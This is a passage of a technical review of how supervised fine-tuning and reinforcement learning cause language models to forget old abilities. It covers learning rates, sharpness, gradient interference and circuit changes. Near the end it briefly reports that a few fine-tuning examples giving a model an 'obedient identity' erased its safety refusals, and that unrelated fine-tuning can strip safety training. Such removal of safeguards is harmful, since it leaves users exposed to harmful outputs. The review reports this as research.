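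*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found a different result in a smaller experiment comparing SFT with distillation on the student's own text. The two models' outputs shifted almost exactly the same distance from the starting model's, but the SFT model kept 83% of its old performance and the distilled model kept 95%. An RL model that shifted about as far forgot almost nothing. The experiment measured distance differently from drift as defined here, so it doesn't directly test the drift law. But it suggests that the source of the text can sometimes matter even when the overall change is the same.

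The comparisons between SFT and RL also depend on how well the researchers tuned SFT, and gentler settings can remove much of the gap.

### When RL forgets

RL can also cause a lot of forgetting. When Chen and colleagues increased the distance between the model's spare peak and the new one from 3 to between 4 and 6, the model trained with RL began to lose the old peak, and it lost more of it as the distance grew.

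*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (July 2026) reports the same problem in real models. It criticises Lai and colleagues' experiments for using datasets two to seven years older than the model, which may have seen similar material in pretraining. Its benchmark has five more recent visual tasks: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. Three Qwen3-VL models learned them in that order. The table compares average accuracy measured just after training on each task with average accuracy after training on all five.

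| Model and method | Just after each task | At the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SFT | 57.5 | 35.3 | 22.2 |
| 2B, GRPO | 55.9 | 44.3 | 11.6 |
| 2B, GSPO | 64.7 | 49.9 | 14.8 |
| 4B, SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| 4B, GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| 4B, GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| 8B, SFT | 62.6 | 42.6 | 20.0 |
| 8B, GRPO | 66.1 | 56.6 | 9.5 |
| 8B, GSPO | 69.4 | 55.6 | 13.8 |

Models trained with GRPO or GSPO, a closely related RL algorithm, forgot less than those trained with SFT, but they still lost between about 10 and 15 points on average across the five tasks. That average includes the final task, which the model has had no chance to forget, so the average loss on the other four was a quarter larger. On 11 existing benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model's average fell from 59.5% to 53.1% with GRPO and to 44.9% with SFT.

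These tasks were also harder for the models at the start. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 34.5% on them before RL, while Lai and colleagues' model averaged 49.5% on its own tasks. Under the filtering argument, a lower success rate means the nearest correct policy is further from the starting model. The two experiments used different models and settings, though, so difficulty is only one possible explanation.

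A penalty for divergence on the current task had mixed effects. The 4-billion-parameter model learned 0.7 points less with the penalty but ended 3.7 points higher, while the 2-billion-parameter model learned 7.1 points less and ended 2.0 points lower.

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, found almost no forgetting in robot-control models. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO on a series of simulated manipulation tasks, using LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. Forgetting stayed below 2% on all three of their main benchmarks. They then changed one part of the method at a time on one of these:

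| Method | Forgetting | Final average success |
|---|---|---|
| RL with LoRA | 0.3% | 81.2% |
| SFT instead of RL | 78.7% | 29.9% |
| RL on all the weights, without LoRA | 40.9% | 7.3% |
| RL with a much smaller network | 11.4% | 13.1% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that preventing forgetting requires a large pretrained model and LoRA as well as RL. But the run without LoRA ended far below the model's starting success rate of 57%. Training had broken down, so the result doesn't show how much a successful run that trained all the weights would have forgotten.

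A model can lose skills during RL even when it trains on a single, unchanging dataset. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that models repeatedly learned and forgot how to answer some prompts, although the prompts came up at random throughout training. Once a model answers a prompt correctly every time, the advantages for that prompt are zero, so it causes no update. This prevents unnecessary changes, but it also means that nothing maintains the skill while updates from other prompts change the shared weights. Models trained on successful answers in the order RL had produced them also forgot more than models trained on the same answers in random order.

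## How much of the forgetting comes from the learning rate?

Often, most of the forgetting comes from the learning rate. Joshi and colleagues repeated five published SFT experiments with lower learning rates and smaller batches. This removed at least 81% of the forgetting in each, and the models usually learned the new task about as well as in the original experiments. The result is the strongest challenge to the idea that distant data cause forgetting, because the demonstrations didn't change. But on one further task, every setting that taught the model much also caused a lot of forgetting. Other researchers who tried a range of learning rates still found that SFT caused more forgetting than RL.

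### Gentler settings on the same data

The batch size is the number of demonstrations the optimiser averages over before each update, so a smaller batch means more updates per epoch.

One of the five experiments came from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), which introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). SDFT trains a model on its own sampled answers, using a copy of the model that sees the demonstration as the teacher. The other four came from Chen and colleagues' comparison of SFT with RL. Joshi and colleagues first reproduced the heavy forgetting with learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴ and batch sizes of 64 or 128. They then changed only the learning rate, to between 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the batch size, to 16 or 32. Each cell gives the gain, then the drop, in percentage points.

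| Starting model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | On-policy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, tool use | 26.1 / 10.7 | 25.1 / 1.4 | 26.1 / 0.6 (SDFT) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 (GRPO) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 (GRPO) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 (GRPO) |
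| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 (GRPO) |

On tool use, the model scored 1.03 points lower on the new task with the gentler settings than with the original ones, but 9.27 points higher on the old tasks. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question. Instruction following benefited most. The IFEval score fell from 73.3% to 40.1% with the original settings, but only to 69.9% with the gentler ones. On MMLU, the model learned less and forgot more with the original settings.

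SFT did not match RL in every experiment. On MMLU, the one-billion-parameter Llama learned more and forgot less with GRPO than with SFT. On IFEval, it forgot less with GRPO but also learned less. The comparison may also favour SFT, because GRPO ran at only one setting per experiment.

The learning rate and the batch size changed together, so these five comparisons can't separate their effects. With 12,000 demonstrations, two epochs take about 190 updates at a batch size of 128 and 1,500 at a batch size of 16, so the gentler runs took many more, smaller steps. In a wider sweep, at learning rates below the one where forgetting became catastrophic, the model generally learned about as much from batches of 16 as from larger ones, or more, without extra forgetting. The low rate therefore seems to limit forgetting, and the extra updates seem to make up for the smaller steps.

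A lower learning rate and smaller batch size also reduced forgetting when a model learned two tasks in succession. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on chemistry questions and then on tool use. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 32 in both stages, SFT reached 64.3% on tool use, but the model lost much of its chemistry ability. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16 in the second stage, SFT preserved the model's chemistry and general abilities about as well as SDFT did.

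### Choosing settings for both learning and retention

Developers usually choose training settings by the score on the new task, which can be a costly habit. In the chemistry experiments, the SFT setting with the best validation score for chemistry gained 2.2 points more than a gentler one and lost 7.1 points more on other tasks. Joshi and colleagues therefore propose choosing the setting with the highest value of

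utility = gain − drop

They tried seven learning rates, from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and three batch sizes, and always trained for two epochs. For SDFT they also varied how quickly the teacher copy follows the student, which gave SDFT twice as many settings. The table shows the gain and drop at the chosen settings, with the drop averaged over nine categories of old abilities. The bar-exam task uses multiple-choice questions from the US Multistate Bar Examination.

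| Starting model and new task | SFT | SDFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, chemistry | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, tool use | 28.5 / 2.8 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, bar exam | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, chemistry | 26.5 / 1.3 | 29.8 / 3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, tool use | 7.6 / 1.6 | 6.9 / 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, bar exam | 19.9 / 5.3 | 24.6 / 3.0 |

SFT and SDFT gave similar results on chemistry and tool use. On the bar exam, models of both sizes learned more and forgot less with SDFT. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on competition mathematics fell by 19 points with SFT and 2 with SDFT, but its IFEval score fell by about 23 points with either method.

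The utility rule counts a point of gain and a point of average drop equally, which won't suit everyone. An alternative is to limit the average drop and choose the setting with the highest gain within that limit. With a limit of 3 points, SFT gains 7.3 points on the bar exam and SDFT gains 18.5. With a limit of 2 points, the gains are nearly equal, at 7.3 for SFT and 8.6 for SDFT.

It is unclear why the bar exam is harder for SFT. The learning rate chosen for the 7-billion-parameter model was 5 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁵ for chemistry and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for tool use. SFT apparently needed larger steps to learn the legal material. Many of the test questions are rewordings of training questions, so remembering legal facts helps, and storing new facts may require larger changes to the model than learning a new way of answering.

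SDFT also tolerates a wider range of learning rates before mild forgetting becomes catastrophic. But on the bar exam, choosing its settings by new-task performance alone increased the gain by only 0.1 points and the forgetting by 3.1 points. Training with SDFT also takes about 1.9 times as much computation as training with SFT.

### A cheaper search

Testing 21 settings on nine categories of old abilities is expensive. Joshi and colleagues suggest a shorter search:

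1. Start with the smallest batch size and the middle learning rate.
2. If the drop is more than 2 points, try lower rates, and otherwise try higher ones. Halve the remaining range each time until it is empty.
3. Take the run with the highest utility and try the next larger batch size at the same rate. If the utility improves, search the learning rates again at that batch size. If not, stop.

Searching seven rates by halving takes three runs, and checking the batch size adds a fourth. On the paper's existing results, this procedure found the best SFT setting for chemistry and tool use. On the bar exam, it chose a setting 2.7 points of utility below the best, probably because the search moves to lower rates once the drop exceeds 2 points, and the best setting had a drop of 9.9 points.

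Developers can also test fewer old abilities. Scores on most of the nine categories tended to fall together, so a few categories can stand in for the rest. The researchers used the chemistry results to choose three: MMLU, competition mathematics and refusal of harmful requests. On the other two tasks, averaging these three led to the same choice of settings as averaging all nine, for both SFT and SDFT. A developer who needs one specific ability should still test it directly, since an average over three others might not show that it had declined.

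### How low does the rate need to be?

No single learning rate is safe for every model and dataset. Even the lowest rate in the sweep above, 5 × 10⁻⁶, was harmful in experiments by Lin and colleagues. They trained three small models on MedCalc, the set of worked medical calculations, and kept the checkpoint with the best MedCalc score from each run. Each cell gives accuracy on MedCalc, then average accuracy on general tests, in per cent.

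| Starting model | Rate of 10⁻⁶ | Rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 / 62.0 | 54.6 / 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 / 78.4 | 57.8 / 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 / 67.3 | 55.1 / 26.6 |

The lower rate preserved far more of the general abilities, but it wasn't free. Qwen2.5-3B lost five points on MedCalc, while Gemma lost nothing.

The choice of tests may partly explain why these models seem more fragile than those of Joshi and colleagues. The general tests covered instruction following, arithmetic word problems and programming, all of which require the model to write out its answers. In the sweeps by Joshi and colleagues, the highest learning rate lowered scores by 20 to 49 points on tests of this kind but by only 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests.

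The demonstrations also affect which learning rates are safe. Lin and colleagues trained models to judge whether a product in an online shop matches a customer's search. A rate of 10⁻⁶ gave the best balance between learning and forgetting when the demonstrations included written reasoning, but 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked about as well when they contained only the correct label.

To explain this, they treat a language model as a compressor, which needs fewer bits to encode text that it predicts well. Suppose that fine-tuning shortens the encoding of the new data by Δ. Under their assumptions, the encoding of the old data lengthens by at most

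k₁ · Δ + k₂ · Δ² · λ

where λ is the size of each step and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but not the first, so the bound leaves room for some forgetting however small the steps are. A second result concerns the largest step that keeps forgetting below a chosen limit. It is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the average number of unlikely tokens in a demonstration. If one dataset has four times as many unlikely tokens per answer as another, its largest safe step is half the size.

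On this account, forgetting depends on the learning rate and the data together. Demonstrations that are far from what the model would write contain more unlikely tokens, so training on them requires smaller steps to keep forgetting within the same limit. The result gives only an upper limit on forgetting, so we can't use it to predict how much will actually happen.

### Equal loss, different forgetting

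A lower learning rate might reduce forgetting simply because the model learns less. Rofin and colleagues tested this by comparing models at the same SFT loss. They fine-tuned four base models with one billion parameters each on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of assistant conversations, at a range of learning rates, and measured their general abilities with six tests. Among models with the same SFT loss, those trained at higher learning rates scored lower on these tests.

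This is direct evidence that the data alone don't determine how much a model forgets, since the models trained on the same demonstrations and fitted them equally well. The drift law could still hold here, because equal training loss doesn't mean equal drift. Two models can give the demonstrated answers the same probability but differ in how much they have changed the probabilities of everything else.

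Rofin and colleagues also compared the models' internal features. As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations, which vary mostly along a limited set of directions. The researchers found these main directions before and after fine-tuning and measured the average angle between the two sets, where zero means the sets are the same. Among models with equal training loss, those fine-tuned at higher learning rates had larger angles, so their features had rotated further.

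Their explanation begins with how the loss and the features change as the optimiser takes a longer step in a given direction. The researchers tested many points along each of the first 100 updates and found that the features rotated almost in proportion to the step's length. The loss curve, however, was convex on average, so the loss fell by less and less for each extra bit of distance.

The simplest convex curve shows the consequence. Suppose that the loss has slope g at the current weights and that its curvature, or sharpness, is S. A gradient step with learning rate η lowers the loss by

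g² · η · (1 − Sη/2)

If the rotation is proportional to η, the rotation per unit of loss removed is proportional to 1/(1 − Sη/2).

| Sharpness × learning rate | Rotation per unit of loss removed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.11 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 |
| 1.6 | 5.00 |

A model in the second row rotates its features 1.8 times as much as one in the first row for the same reduction in loss. At a value of 2, the features still rotate, but the loss doesn't fall because the step overshoots the minimum and lands at a point on the other side with the same loss.

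This argument depends on rotations adding up from step to step instead of cancelling out. The larger final angles at higher rates suggest that they do. The evidence that rotation causes forgetting is weaker, because the experiment shows only that the two increase together. Rofin and colleagues compared models by training loss, not by accuracy on new prompts, so a developer can't tell from their results which learning rate offers the best compromise.

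### Longer pretraining can make forgetting worse

The formula depends on the product of sharpness and learning rate, so doubling the sharpness has the same effect as doubling the rate. Rofin and colleagues use this to explain a result that Springer, Goyal and colleagues named catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). Longer pretraining made a base model better, but after SFT the model could be worse than one with less pretraining.

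Pretraining tends to raise a network's sharpness to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Beyond that limit, the loss would stop falling. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which raises the limit. Cutting the rate to a tenth, for example, makes the limit ten times as high. The model can then settle in a narrower valley of the loss, where a fine-tuning step of a given size raises the pretraining loss more.

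Calculating the exact sharpness of a large model takes too much computation, so the researchers estimated it by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. For two of the models they studied, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, the learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining and fell at the end. In both, sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. The researchers also fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints from different points in pretraining with identical settings, and forgetting rose sharply in the checkpoints saved after the rate began to fall.

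This timing suggests that the falling learning rate, not just the amount of text, makes models fragile. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. Pretraining loss also tends to drop quickly while the rate is falling, so the model may be storing more knowledge at the same time as it becomes sharper.

In a cleaner test, described in *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained tiny models of six million parameters on English at different learning rates. They stopped each model at the same English loss, then fine-tuned all of them on Spanish to the same Spanish loss. Models with a higher pretraining rate forgot less English, and so did models with a lower fine-tuning rate. Since the models were equally good at English before fine-tuning, the effect of the pretraining rate can't come from some having more to lose.

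### Limits to what a lower rate can do

The same experiment shows that lowering the fine-tuning learning rate eventually stops reducing forgetting. At very low rates, the optimiser follows almost the same path whatever the step size, so halving the rate doubles the number of steps needed to reach the target loss but leaves forgetting unchanged. Marek and colleagues found that some forgetting remained even at these rates, which fits the first term in Lin and colleagues' bound.

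One cause of the remaining forgetting is a lack of spare capacity. Earlier research cited by Marek and colleagues suggests that a language model can store about two to four bits per parameter, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a model with six million parameters. Marek and colleagues pretrained one model of this size on 20 tokens per parameter and another on about 17,000. They then trained both models on Spanish while penalising changes in each model's predictions on English-like text it had generated. The first model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second had little capacity left and could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

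Size had a similar effect, with larger models forgetting less than smaller ones at equal pretraining loss. However, nearly all of the experiments used very small models, with fewer than 50 million parameters. The problem may still matter in practice, especially for small models, because some current models are trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, far more than older ones. It is unlikely to be the main cause of the forgetting in the SFT reruns, since gentler settings removed most of that forgetting without adding any capacity. Even the 14-billion-parameter Qwen forgot catastrophically at high learning rates.

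### Experiments that still found a gap

Shenfeld and colleagues compared RL with the best of many SFT settings, and SFT still caused more forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model never matched its accuracy at the higher rate, even with ten epochs instead of two. The table compares these experiments with the main sweep by Joshi and colleagues.

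| | SFT learning rates | Batch sizes | New tasks | How they chose settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 to 128 | Mathematics, chemistry, tool use | Best trade-offs between new and old tasks |
| Chen and colleagues | One main rate per model size | 64 or 128 | IFEval, MMLU, Countdown | Fixed in advance, with one test of a lower rate |
| Joshi and colleagues | 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ | 16 to 64 | Chemistry, tool use, bar exam | Highest gain minus drop |

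The disagreement with Chen and colleagues probably comes from different settings. They tested a lower learning rate only for Self-SFT, comparing 10⁻⁴ with 10⁻⁵ and nothing in between. The successful reruns of the one-billion-parameter Llama used a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a batch size of 16 and answers from a stronger model.

For the larger models, with seven or eight billion parameters, Chen and colleagues report a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ in their appendix, but Joshi and colleagues found 5 × 10⁻⁵ in the released training script. The higher rate is more likely to have produced the published SFT results. Training Llama 3.1 8B on IFEval at 5 × 10⁻⁵ caused a drop of 25.9 points, close to the published 27.8. At 5 × 10⁻⁶ the drop was only 1.6 points, even with a smaller batch and therefore more updates.

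The conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues is harder to explain. They trained the same model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on the same chemistry dataset as Joshi and colleagues. They found that high accuracy required a substantial loss of old abilities, whereas Joshi and colleagues' model gained 34.6 points on chemistry and lost 1.4 on old abilities. Yet Shenfeld and colleagues' SFT grid included the setting that Joshi and colleagues found best for chemistry, a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ with a batch size of 16. It also included a rate of 10⁻⁵ with the same batch size, which was the gentler setting in the tool-use rerun.

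The two teams may differ partly in emphasis. Both found that gaining the last few points of accuracy on the new task causes the most forgetting, and choosing settings to maximise gain minus drop means stopping short of those points. But emphasis can't explain the whole difference, because the gentler chemistry run came within a few points of the best SFT result. Joshi and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the amount of SFT forgetting reported in the SDFT paper, even when they chose settings only by performance on the new task, and they don't know why.

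The most important gap in the evidence is mathematics, which the reruns did not include. Shenfeld and colleagues found the largest difference between SFT and RL there, with demonstrations from DeepSeek R1. The reruns also didn't compare SFT with RL on chemistry or tool use, so RL might still forget less than well-tuned SFT on those tasks.

The reruns show that a model can learn from someone else's answers with little forgetting, so on-policy data isn't always necessary. The drift law could still hold, because a lower learning rate may reduce forgetting by keeping the model closer to its starting point. Joshi and colleagues did not measure drift. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the source of the demonstrations and the learning rate independently, and record drift in every run.

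### Long reasoning demonstrations

Lower learning rates don't always look better in short training runs. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one epoch, Qwen3-14B-Base was much better at mathematics but worse at following instructions. With a smaller learning rate, the results outside mathematics were even weaker.

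Longer training reversed many of the early losses. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and eight epochs, the model's IFEval score ended at 68.9%, above its starting 64.2%, and its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 44.1% to 63.3%. Its answers became very long early in training, then shortened as its scores recovered. Broad losses appeared only when the researchers doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 epochs. Safety was an exception, because the model became more willing to answer harmful requests.

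Different starting models may explain why these results seem to contradict the advice to use a low rate. Ren and colleagues began with base models, which have less instruction-following ability to lose and can gain some from almost any well-written answers. Joshi and colleagues began with finished assistants and trained for at most three epochs, so their experiments can't show whether the abilities lost early would have returned with more training.

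Even base models don't always recover. Ren and colleagues trained another base model, InternLM2.5-20B, on the same solutions for eight epochs, and its IFEval score ended at 46.9%, down from 51.1%.

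## What changes inside the model, and is the lost ability gone?

Fine-tuning changes answers to prompts outside the dataset because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. But a model that answers wrongly may still have the underlying ability. Researchers have often recovered much of it with a little retraining or a small edit to the weights, so it must still have been stored. Other losses, especially of individual facts, build up slowly and look permanent.

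### How training on one prompt affects another

Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on the new task and g_old the gradient of the loss on an old one. A training step with learning rate η changes the weights by −η · g_new. If the step is small, it changes the old task's loss by about

−η · (g_old · g_new)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the step also improves performance on the old task, but if it is negative, the step makes that performance worse, which researchers call gradient interference.

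Suppose that a model has two weights, the new task's gradient is (2, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1. The step changes the weights by (−0.2, −0.1) and lowers the new task's loss by about 0.5. Its effect on an old task depends on that task's gradient:

| Old task's gradient | Dot product | Change in the old task's loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | −0.30 |
| (1, −2) | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 0.5) | −1.5 | +0.15 |

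A one-layer model shows where the dot product comes from. Each logit in such a model is a weighted sum of the prompt's features x. Training on the demonstrated token d for prompt x changes the logit of token v on another prompt x′ by

η · (x · x′) · (1[v = d] − π(v|x))

The last factor is the usual push from the cross-entropy loss, and x · x′ measures how much the two prompts' features overlap. The other prompt therefore gets a scaled copy of the same push, whether or not it suits that prompt. If chemistry demonstrations always open with "Let me think", the model also becomes more likely to open that way on a coding prompt with similar features.

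### When the old task is already well learned

If the model is already as good as it can get at the old task, g_old is close to zero and so is the first-order estimate. The next term in the expansion then matters most. For a total weight change Δ, it is

½ · Δᵀ F Δ

where F is the Fisher matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities on old prompts are to each combination of weight changes. (The exact term uses the curvature of the old loss, which equals F when the model's probabilities match the old data.) The same expression approximates KL(π0‖π) on the old prompts.

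Suppose F is 10 for the first weight, 0.1 for the second and zero elsewhere. Changing the first weight by 0.2 raises the old loss by ½ · 10 · 0.2², or 0.2. The same change to the second weight raises it by only 0.002. This is why the size of a weight change alone is a poor measure of forgetting, and why elastic weight consolidation protects some weights more than others.

*TSRL* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to argue that a model forgets less if it trains on demonstrations only where it fails. The argument depends on a local approximation, which is most accurate for small changes. Fisher-weighted weight change predicted forgetting only weakly in ParityMNIST, so the approximation probably becomes inaccurate over a full training run. The formula's result also can't be negative, so it can't describe old tasks that improve.

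### Interference in language models

*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) tested whether opposed gradients predict forgetting. It sorted questions by whether a language model could answer them, then trained the model on the ones it got wrong. Among the questions whose gradients opposed those of the training data, the third with the strongest opposition accounted for most of the forgetting.

Freezing parts of the model during fine-tuning gives more direct evidence. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) identified the components that mattered for two tasks, froze them, and fine-tuned the rest of the model on the first task. In every combination tested, the model performed between 2% and 84% better on the second task than it did after ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing components can also limit what the model learns,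 so the comparison is fair only if the model improves equally on the first task under both methods.

Interference may be weaker in large models. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) compares the gradient from ordinary text with the gradient from a special task added to the training data. Their cosine similarity, which is zero for perpendicular gradients, averaged 0.10 in a model with 20 million parameters and less than 0.0001 in one with a billion. With more weights, two tasks are less likely to rely on the same ones. But perpendicular gradients remove only the first-order effect, so large steps can still do damage, as they did to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen at high learning rates.

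### Changes in representations and circuits

Shenfeld and colleagues worried that benchmark scores might not distinguish real losses from superficial changes in format, so they also compared the models' internal representations. They gave random Wikipedia paragraphs to the starting model and to versions fine-tuned with SFT or RL, then checked whether the fine-tuned models treated the same paragraphs as similar as the starting model did. On a scale where 1 means that these relationships haven't changed, the score was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, although both fine-tuned models were about equally accurate on the new task.

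SFT evidently reorganised the model much more, even for text unrelated to the training data, but it is less clear that this caused the forgetting. In ParityMNIST, changes in internal activations were a fairly poor predictor of forgetting, and a model can rearrange its representations without losing the information in them. For the same reason, it is unclear whether the rotation of features at high learning rates causes forgetting.

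Rojas Nunez and colleagues looked for changes in circuits, sets of components that together produce a behaviour. They studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in the text. To find a circuit in Qwen2.5-3B, they took a chemistry question and an altered version of it, for example with the answer options swapped. They then searched for a small set of heads whose activations, when copied from one version to the other, changed the model's answer to match.

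The table shows the circuits found in the starting model, after SFT, and after further training with RL. The last column gives the overlap expected if each later circuit were chosen at random from the model's 576 heads.

| Model | Heads in the circuit | Original heads kept | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 297 | – | – |
| After SFT | 265 | 52% | 46% |
| After SFT and then RL | 296 | 68% | 51% |

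SFT and RL preserved similar amounts of the original circuit while accuracy on the new task was low. Above about 65% accuracy, the SFT model kept much less of it, which Rojas Nunez and colleagues call a "breaking point". In the high-accuracy runs, the share of original heads fell from 63.5% after one epoch of SFT to 59.0% after two, while with RL it rose from 69.8% to 72.5%.

These results are hard to interpret. An overlap of 52% is barely above chance, so either SFT replaced nearly the whole circuit or the search gives unstable results. Repeating the search on an unchanged model would help tell which. The circuits were also for the new task, chemistry, so they don't directly show what happened to old abilities such as following instructions. If the measurements are reliable, though, RL brought back heads that had dropped out of the circuit during SFT, which would mean SFT had not destroyed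 them.

### How correct demonstrations can cause wrong answers

The one-layer model in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* shows how fitting a teacher's style can produce wrong answers. Its one-token answers form two classes, such as "yes" and "no", and each class contains several equally correct ways of writing the same answer. The score of each token is the sum of two parts:

score of token = average score of its class + style preference for that token

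On any given prompt, SFT and RL change the difference between the class averages in the same direction. RL's change is smaller, because it is multiplied by the probability that the model already gives to the correct class. But they treat style differently. From a start with no style preferences, exact RL updates create none, whereas an average SFT step adds a preference that includes

(η/2) · (ρ − 1/M) · μ

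where ρ is how often the teacher uses this token when its class is correct, M is the number of tokens in the class, and μ is the average of the new prompts' features. The new preference thus also affects old prompts whose features overlap with μ.

For example, suppose that the correct answer to an old prompt is "no". The tokens "no" and "No" each have a score of 1.0, and "yes" and "Yes" each have 0.6. The new demonstrations use "no" and "No" equally often but always write "Yes" with a capital. After fine-tuning, the scores on the old prompt might be:

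| | no | No | yes | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| After | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The average score of each class has not changed, but "Yes" now has the highest score, so the model gives the wrong answer. The two forms of "no" still have a total probability of 57%, down from 60%, so adding up the probabilities within each class would still give the right answer.

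The proof assumes that the model starts with perfect accuracy and that the teacher has a stronger style preference in one class than in the other. Under these assumptions, SFT causes errors on both the old and the new task for a limited period, while RL causes none. With small enough steps, further SFT eventually removes the errors. In simulations with eight tasks, the difference disappeared when the teachers had no style preferences and each update averaged over enough prompts to remove sampling noise.

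The analysis shows that style alone can cause forgetting, but not that it does so in large language models. All the tasks use the same rule to determine the correct class, so the model never has to learn new content. Real demonstrations usually include new content as well as a new style.

### Does the model still have the ability?

In 2024, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that a fine-tuned model may fail because it infers the wrong task from the prompt. They called this implicit inference. Palit, Draye and colleagues note in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) that the 2024 work showed that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities.

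We can write the idea as a mixture:

π(y|x) = Σ P(task|x) · π(y|x, task)

The sum runs over the tasks the prompt might describe. Fine-tuning can lower accuracy by changing the first factor, so that the model attempts the wrong task (misdirection), or the second, so that it performs the right task badly (overwriting). In the table below, the model always fails when it infers the wrong task, and a clearer prompt raises the probability that it infers the right one to 0.99.

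| | Infers the right task | Succeeds at that task | Accuracy | Accuracy with a clearer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Misdirected | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Overwritten | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The two damaged models get the same score on an ordinary benchmark, and only the clearer prompt shows a difference between them. Language models don't literally choose from a list of tasks, so in practice the distinction is a matter of degree.

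Earlier work on small models also suggested that fine-tuning often hides abilities. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained models on artificial tasks such as counting letters. Fine-tuning tended to add a small change, which they called a wrapper, on top of the old ability. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few steps on the original data, could bring the old behaviour back. They warned that developers could likewise remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on something unrelated.

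### Facts that disappear and come back

To test whether a language model still has knowledge it no longer uses, researchers need to know exactly what it learned. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

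At various points in training, the researchers copied the model and retrained the copy for one epoch on questions about half of the first group of people, then tested it on the other half. The retraining didn't include the tested facts, so the copy could answer correctly only if the model had kept them. Accuracy was nearly 100% for the copy taken after 150 steps of training on the new people, and 96% for the copy taken at the end. Almost all of the apparent forgetting was therefore a failure to use stored facts. The gradients of the old and new tasks pointed in opposite directions during those first 150 steps, so gradient interference can stop a model from using knowledge without erasing it.

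The same study found a sudden loss and recovery of safety behaviour in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training on ten examples that gave the model a new, obedient identity lowered its safety score from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals of harmful requests raised it back to about 99%. The recovery is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge because the test contained only harmful requests. A model that had learned to refuse everything would also get a perfect score.

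In October 2026, Palit and colleagues found that old facts can return without retraining on old data. They pretrained a model on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, using a separate list of possible answers for each group, such as different home towns. They then trained it on new people, with all the answers taken from B's list. Recall of the facts about A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. When the new answers came from both lists, recall for both groups declined slowly without collapsing.

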